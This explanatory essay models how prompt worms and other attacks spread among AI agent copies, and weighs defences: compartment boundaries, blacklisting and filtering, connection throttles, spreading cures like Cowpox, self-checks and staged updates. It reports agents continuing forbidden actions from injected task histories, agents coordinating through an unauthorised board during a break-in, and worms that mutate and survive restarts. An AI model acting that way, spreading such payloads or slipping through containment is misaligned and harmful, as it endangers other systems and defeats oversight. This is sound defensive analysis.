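Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 0.1 seconds to get halfway round the Earth. Between planets and stars, signals travel at the full speed of light, but the distances are much greater.

| Distance | Shortest one-way delay | How long it seems at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres of fibre in a data centre | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond |
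| Halfway round the Earth by fibre | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 2 to 15 days |
| The Sun to the nearest other star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years |

On Earth, light delay limits an attack only if everything else is very fast. A victim that takes five seconds to read a message at human speed would take five milliseconds at 1,000 times that speed. The 0.1-second trip between opposite sides of the world would then account for most of *T*. Thirty doublings at that distance would take about three seconds, which would seem like 53 minutes to the minds.

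An attacker could avoid most of this delay by infecting nearby copies first, and fast minds would have reason to live close together. Two minds running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within about 10 kilometres of each other to exchange a question and an answer in a tenth of a subjective second. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few very dense cities. Running faster may therefore lead minds to gather where distance would slow an attack least.

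Even a long light delay doesn't give distant copies advance warning of an attack. Suppose an attack leaves Earth for Mars and defenders on Earth notice it an hour later. If their warning travels at the same speed, it reaches Mars an hour after the attack does, whether the trip takes three minutes or 22. The gap would still be an hour on a trip to another star, which would take more than four years.

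A warning can overtake an attack that has more data to send. At 4 megabits a second, a 500-gigabyte model takes more than 11 days to transmit, so a short warning sent a week after the start would arrive well before the transfer finished, provided it didn't have to queue behind the file. A warning can also overtake an attack that has to infect machines along the way. Palisade's chain took 54 minutes per hop, while a message from Canada could have reached the machine in India almost at once. A warning can't overtake an attack that fits in a short message and goes directly to its victims.

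Light delay alone doesn't reduce the final number of victims, because that number depends on R0, which is the same whether a message takes a second or a year to arrive.

The time spent sending data or overcoming a victim can reduce the number of copies infected, because it keeps the attacker busy. Suppose defenders clean each infected copy after an hour on average. If a copy needs ten minutes for each victim, it infects six others on average before it is cleaned. If it needs two hours, it infects an average of only half a victim, and the outbreak dies out. Light delay doesn't reduce the number infected in this way if the attack needs no reply, because an infected copy can send a message to Mars every second without waiting for earlier ones to arrive.

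## Isolation by design, and cures that use the same links

Geography doesn't separate copies on a network, but the people who run them can divide them into compartments, which are groups whose contact with each other is deliberately limited. Compartments keep an attack local only if R*, the average number of new compartments that one infected compartment infects, stays below 1.

### How tight a boundary has to be

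The formula for R* has the same form as for towns and herds, with messages in place of travellers:

R* = *n* × *t* × *m* × *p*.

Here *n* is the number of infected copies in the compartment, and *t* is the number of rounds they stay active. Each copy sends *m* messages across the boundary per round, and each message has a probability *p* of starting an outbreak in another compartment.

Suppose an attack infects a compartment of a million copies, they stay active for 100 rounds, and 1% of messages across the boundary succeed. R* is then 1,000,000 × *m*, so it stays below 1 only if each copy sends fewer than one message across the boundary per million rounds, or about one every two years if a round lasts a minute. If each copy instead sent one a day, R* would be about 700.

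With these numbers, the whole compartment can send at most 100 messages during the outbreak, however many copies it holds. In a compartment of 1,000, each copy could send one message per 1,000 rounds, a thousand times the rate in the larger one. Larger compartments therefore need tighter boundaries, and they also lose more copies when an attack gets in. But if compartments are very small, most of a copy's working partners will be in other compartments.

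An attack can still destroy many copies when R* is just below 1. It infects an average of 1/(1 − R*) compartments, including the first, which is two at an R* of 0.5 and ten at 0.9. If each compartment holds a million copies, an R* of 0.9 means an average loss of ten million copies.

A fast shutdown allows a much looser boundary. The table assumes the number of infected copies doubles every round until it reaches a million, and somebody then shuts down the whole compartment. The middle column adds up the infected copies over all rounds.

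| Shutdown after | Infected copies, summed over rounds | R* stays below 1 if each copy sends fewer than one outside message per |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 1,023 | 10 rounds |
| 15 rounds | 32,767 | 330 rounds |
| 20 rounds | 1.05 million | 10,500 rounds |
| 100 rounds | about 81 million | 810,000 rounds |

Shutting down after 10 rounds instead of 100 lets each copy send about 80,000 times as many messages, because almost all infections happen in the last few doublings.

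### Boundaries that leak

These calculations count only the channels that the designers know about. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for others in 14 public setups for running AI agents. Most of these setups are for tests in which each agent works on its own task. One of them, mini-SWE-agent, puts each agent in a separate container, a walled-off software environment, but connects the containers to one network by default. The researchers started a small server in one container and read three freshly generated markers from it in another. They supplied the server's address themselves, so the test shows that the path exists, but not that an agent would find it. Switching off the second container's network closed the path.

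Agents have found shared channels outside such tests. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that used an unauthorised message board during a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. It is unclear how they all came to use the same board. They may have told each other about it through an unnoticed channel, or each may have found it independently.

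The 1% success rate could also be far too low. In 20 test scenarios, the researchers gave agents a record of unfinished work that ended just before a forbidden action, and told them to continue. Depending on the model, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 40% to 95% of the scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% when they had an ordinary task. Asking them directly to take the action also worked less often than giving them the record. The record appeared as the agent's own history, so a message from another compartment would probably persuade fewer of them. But if half of all messages succeeded, the whole compartment could send only two during an outbreak, instead of 100. Letting copies send finished results across a boundary may be safer than letting them hand over half-finished tasks.

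### How long defenders have

An outbreak that starts on one machine needs about 16 doublings to reach 75,000 machines, the number Slammer infected. The table shows how long this takes at three speeds, ignoring the slowdown as victims run out.

| Doubling time | Until 750 machines (1%) | Until 75,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (published for Slammer) | 1.4 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 30 minutes (one new victim per post on Moltbook) | 4.8 hours | 8.1 hours |
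| 1.2 hours (estimated for WannaCry) | 11 hours | 19 hours |

If Slammer really doubled every six seconds, as its early growth suggests, the last figure in the first row falls to 1.6 minutes.

Defenders have to notice the attack, choose a response and carry it out within this time. A response that takes effect four doublings before the end saves about 94% of the machines. Four doublings take nearly five hours at WannaCry's speed but 34 seconds at Slammer's. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw a faulty file from its own servers, which is about one doubling time for WannaCry and 550 for Slammer.

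### Blocking the sender or blocking the message

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to contain a worm like Code Red. They focused on blocking its traffic because patches come too late. Developing and testing a patch usually takes days, and during the real Code Red outbreak it took 16 days for most machines to get one.

Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines that defenders know to be infected. Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. In the first simulations comparing the two, every network took part and all received each alert at the same moment. The worm had 360,000 possible victims, and each infected machine made 10 scans a second. To keep infections below 1% after 24 hours, blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes, and filtering within two hours.

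An infected machine making 10 scans a second finds a victim about every 20 minutes, which sets the deadline for blacklisting. If defenders block the machine sooner, it infects fewer than one other on average, so R0 is below 1. Filtering has a later deadline because a single description of the worm stops every infected machine at once. The worm can double many times before defenders have to act, and a larger population gives them slightly longer. Blacklisting has to block each newly infected machine separately, so its deadline doesn't depend on how many doublings the worm needs to reach everyone.

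If a worm makes 100 scans a second, defenders must blacklist within three minutes or filter within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 scans a second, they must filter within about two minutes. Slammer was in this range, because its 4,000 scans a second with 75,000 targets are equivalent to about 830 scans a second with 360,000 targets.

Filtering also depends on recognising the worm. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that changed its form with every infection would need a new description each time, making filtering no better than blacklisting. The OpenClaw agents that rewrote a prompt worm at each hop came close to producing such a worm.

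Filtering was much less effective with incomplete coverage than in the researchers' ideal case. They placed the vulnerable machines on a map of the internet's 11,582 networks and let only some of the networks filter traffic, with a two-hour reaction time. When 75% of networks protected their own customers, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering at the 40 largest internet providers kept that share below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through them.

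Against a worm making 100 scans a second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however fast they reacted. The paper attributes this to the 0.3% of paths between networks that these providers don't cover, but its table gives 1.1% for paths between individual machines. If these uncovered paths were spread evenly, a worm confined to them could still multiply more than a thousandfold in 24 hours. A boundary that stops 99% of an attack's messages makes the attack about 100 times slower, which is not enough if infected copies stay active for a long time.

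### Limiting new contacts

Defenders can also limit how fast each machine makes new contacts, without having to recognise the attack. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to those it has contacted recently.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a program on this idea. It lets a machine connect freely to the five addresses it has used most recently. Attempts to reach any other address join a queue, and the program releases one address from the queue each second. If the queue reaches 100 attempts, the program blocks all new connections. A user who opens several new websites might wait a second or two, but a fast worm fills the queue almost at once.

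The program stopped Nimda, a real worm, after a quarter of a second, by which time only one connection attempt had got out. It took 5.4 seconds to stop a test worm that made 20 attempts a second, and five got out. (Some of the times for faster worms are shorter than their average rates would allow, perhaps because they send attempts in bursts.)

The benefit depended on how many machines had the program. On a network of 16 machines without it, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Installing the program on a quarter or half of the machines hardly changed this. With it on three quarters, the worm reached only about half of the machines in the same time, and with it on all 16, the worm did not spread. Moore and colleagues thought Williamson's original proposal could slow a worm up to tenfold but would leave its growth exponential. The later program does better because it cuts off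 the infected machine.

This limit of one new address a second would give much less protection to copies that know each other's addresses. Under it, Slammer would have needed about 16 hours to find a victim, but a worm with a directory of copies could still double about every second. The limit also wouldn't restrict how many messages the worm could send to each copy's five most recent contacts. A limit of one new contact a day would stretch 30 doublings to about a month, but copies that often need new partners could hardly work under it.

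Defenders can also interrupt what happens after a message arrives. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Morris-II, a prompt worm for email assistants, spreads only if the assistant stores the message, finds it again later and reuses its text in a reply. Since all three steps are necessary, halving the success rate of any one of them halves R0.

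### A cure that spreads like the attack

Blocking protects healthy copies, but infected ones still need to be cleaned. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent a cure along the same links as the attack. They used the setting of the Agent Smith experiments, in which a malicious picture spread because each agent's search of its album ranked it above the others.

The researchers gave 4 of 128 agents an inspector, an AI model that reads the agent's own replies and judges whether they are harmful. When the inspector flags a reply, the agent makes a new picture, either by altering the malicious one or by starting from a harmless one. It adjusts this picture until the search ranks it slightly above the malicious picture. Agents that hold both pictures then choose the harmless one and pass it on in ordinary conversation, which spreads the cure. A healthy agent that receives the cure is protected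 until newer pictures push the cure out of its album.

The inspector misjudged about 15% of individual replies. This mattered little because a guarded agent usually received the malicious picture several times and so had several chances to notice it. The table shows the results for one version of the attack, with cures made from the malicious picture.

| | Infected at least once by round 32 | Infected in round 32 | Infected in round 50 | Highest share at one time |
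|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 86% | 94% | 99% |
| Cowpox on 4 of 128 agents | 91% | 55% | 3% | 74% |

Three other versions of the attack gave similar results. Some of the published figures for round 16 can't be right, because they show more agents infected in that round than had been infected in total up to that point. The figures for later rounds don't have this problem.

Cowpox cured nearly all the agents but spared only about one in ten from infection. The guarded agents can't make a cure until the attack reaches one of them. If the picture reaches agents in random order, it infects about 25 of 128 agents before reaching the first of four guards, and with four guards among a million agents it would infect about 200,000. If 3% of the agents are guards, it infects only about 30 before reaching one, whether the population is a thousand or a million. The experiments fit this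 reasoning. With four guards, the peak share of agents infected was higher among 512 agents than among 128. With 16 guards among 128 agents, the peak fell to about 40%.

A short calculation shows when the cure wins in the long run. Let *c* be the share of agents with the cure and *i* the share that are infected. When a cured agent questions an uncured one, it passes on the cure with probability *ε*. When an infected agent questions a cured one, it reinfects it with probability *η*. If no agent ever forgets a picture, the cured share changes at the rate

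d*c*/d*t* = *c* [*ε*(1 − *c*) − *ηi*]/2.

The infected agents are all among the uncured, so *i* is never larger than 1 − *c*. So if *ε* is greater than *η*, the bracket stays positive until every agent is cured. This means that a cure that replaces the attack more easily than the attack replaces it eventually cures every agent, however late it starts, although a late start allows many more infections along the way.

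An attacker can respond by improving the malicious picture until it ranks above the cure. Wu and colleagues tried this in round 65 and got a second, much smaller outbreak. They argue that the defender has the easier task, because a cure only has to rank high in the search, while the malicious picture also has to make the agent produce a harmful sentence.

The same difference helped when the agents were less alike. The researchers randomly gave each agent one of two AI models and one of two search systems. The malicious picture spread less well, but the cure worked almost as well as before. A varied group of minds could therefore be harder to attack without being much harder to cure, if the cure depends on fewer of their features than the attack does. A cure for an attack on one template's reasoning might not have this advantage.

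### Curing each agent separately

The cure can make agents more alike. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) measured the variety of pictures that agents chose over 64 rounds. In the main tests, the malicious picture reduced variety to 27% to 29% of its level without an attack. With Cowpox, it was still only 41% to 60% of that level, because agents kept choosing the cure. Cowpox's developers also noticed that conversations could become monotonous.

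Ma and colleagues propose that each agent check itself before talking to others. The agent uses its own album to simulate conversations between several invented characters. A healthy agent usually chooses different pictures for different characters, while an infected agent keeps choosing the same one and saying similar things about it. If an infection looks recent, the agent deletes its newest picture. Otherwise it splits the album in half, tests each half, and keeps splitting the suspicious parts until only a few suspect pictures are left, which it deletes.

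With this defence, at most 5.5% of agents were ever infected in the main tests, and often none were, even though four of the 128 carried the picture at the start. The variety of pictures stayed at 100%. In the same tests, Cowpox usually let every agent become infected at some point.

The comparison favours the local defence because every agent used it, while Cowpox needs only a few guarded agents. The local defence also had a smaller advantage in variety on one of the other models, where variety fell to 54% with it and to 18% with Cowpox. Two different models have infection results that are identical to the last decimal, both with no defence and with Cowpox, which suggests a copying error.

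Self-checks roughly doubled the running time, and about 6% to 7% of healthy agents failed them. In a separate test of the cleaning step, agents removed 98% of the malicious pictures but also lost about 19% of the harmless ones. If a billion healthy digital minds checked themselves and failed at the same rate as those agents, more than 60 million would start deleting memories. The check might also miss an attack that left a mind's behaviour varied.

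### Central updates and staged release

Whoever maintains the template could instead send a cure directly to every copy. If the copies check for updates once an hour, they all have the cure within an hour. Passing it at random among a billion copies takes about 52 steps, so the central update is faster only if each step takes more than about 70 seconds.

A central update also doesn't have to catch up with the attack by spreading from copy to copy. If an attack and a cure that spreads between copies both double once per step, and the cure starts ten steps later, the attack stays about a thousand times as common as the cure until it begins to run out of victims. The cure may therefore reach most copies only after the attack has. A central update can reach healthy copies first, provided somebody finds the cure and sends it in time.

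The maintainer's servers can be a bottleneck. Sending a one-megabyte cure to a billion copies over a single 100-gigabit-per-second link takes about 22 hours. Copies could share the work by passing the cure on, but a copy that accepts changes from its neighbours could also accept an attack. The maintainer's digital signature would reduce this risk. Only the maintainer can produce it, but any copy can check it, so a copy could accept a signed cure without trusting the neighbour that sent it. Signatures don't help if the maintainer makes a mistake or an attacker takes over the maintainer's systems.

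Staged release limits the harm from a bad update. The maintainer sends each update to a few copies, watches for problems, and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the machines it crashed and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Each stage has to last long enough for a fault to appear. A crash shows up within minutes, but malicious code that waits a month before acting would go unnoticed in a release that finishes sooner.

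The same pauses delay a good update. Suppose an attack has infected 1,000 of a billion copies when the cure is ready, and testing the cure in stages takes three hours. At WannaCry's doubling time of 1.2 hours, the number infected rises to about 5,700 during testing. If the number doubles every ten minutes, it rises to more than 200 million.

A maintainer could release changes to the template slowly and simple blocking rules quickly. But a quick rule can also do great damage, as CrowdStrike showed when it sent out a faulty file in a rapid update about new threats. It might be safer to let an emergency message do only one thing, such as close the boundaries between compartments for three hours. That would give the maintainer time to test the cure in stages, and a false alarm would interrupt contact for three hours.

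### Slow worms, repeated attacks and blocked repairs

A patient attacker can avoid limits on traffic. Moore and colleagues mention a proposed worm that hides in existing communication. Such a worm could spread among copies by adding itself to messages they were going to send anyway, so the number of messages and contacts would look normal.

The boundary would still slow this worm, but R* rises the longer the infection goes unnoticed. Suppose a compartment holds a million copies, each copy sends one message outside it every ten million rounds, and 1% of these messages succeed. R* is 0.1 if the infection lasts 100 rounds, but reaches 1 if it lasts 1,000. Defenders could limit this time by restoring every copy to a clean state on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm, but the copies would lose any memories that nobody had checked and saved. Restarting the copies wouldn't be enough, because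 the worm in the OpenClaw experiments survived restarts by staying in the agents' own files.

Isolation does less against an attacker who can reach every compartment from outside. If all copies share a flaw, the attacker can send the same message to each compartment, and the worm never has to cross a boundary. If the attacks come one at a time, defenders can use the first to find the flaw and repair the other compartments, but simultaneous attacks give no such warning. Isolation also doesn't make identical copies more resistant. Running different templates in different compartments would help, but only if the templates don't share the flaw.

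Boundaries can also keep out help, as when firewalls cut WannaCry off from its kill switch. A separate channel could let warnings through safely if it carried only a few signed codes, each with a fixed meaning, because an attacker couldn't use them to persuade anyone. Repairs are harder to let through safely because they have to change how a copy works, and a channel that allows such changes can also deliver an attack.

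### What copies lose by working apart

Copies in separate compartments would also lose some of the benefits of working together, and researchers have only begun to measure this loss. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated teams of AI agents in which an attacker had taken over one member. The defences they tested reduced the spread of malicious instructions but tended to make the agents worse at cooperating.

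How a team is organised may matter as much as how much its members communicate. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), the first infected agent directly caused much of the spread among coding agents, and spread was weaker when the attack had to pass through more agents. But *architecture matters for multi agent security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that no arrangement was safe everywhere. Its experiments varied the agents' roles, links and memory across six models, and the safest pattern of links in one environment was the riskiest in another. Security was not correlated with performance in these experiments, so a safer team is not necessarily less capable.

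The drawbacks of isolation also depend on how much a limit interferes with normal work. The researchers who tried the limit on new connections reported no network problems, because they rarely contacted many new machines at once. Copies that each keep one person company could work almost as well without ever messaging each other, but a thousand copies writing one program would be badly hampered unless they were all in the same compartment.
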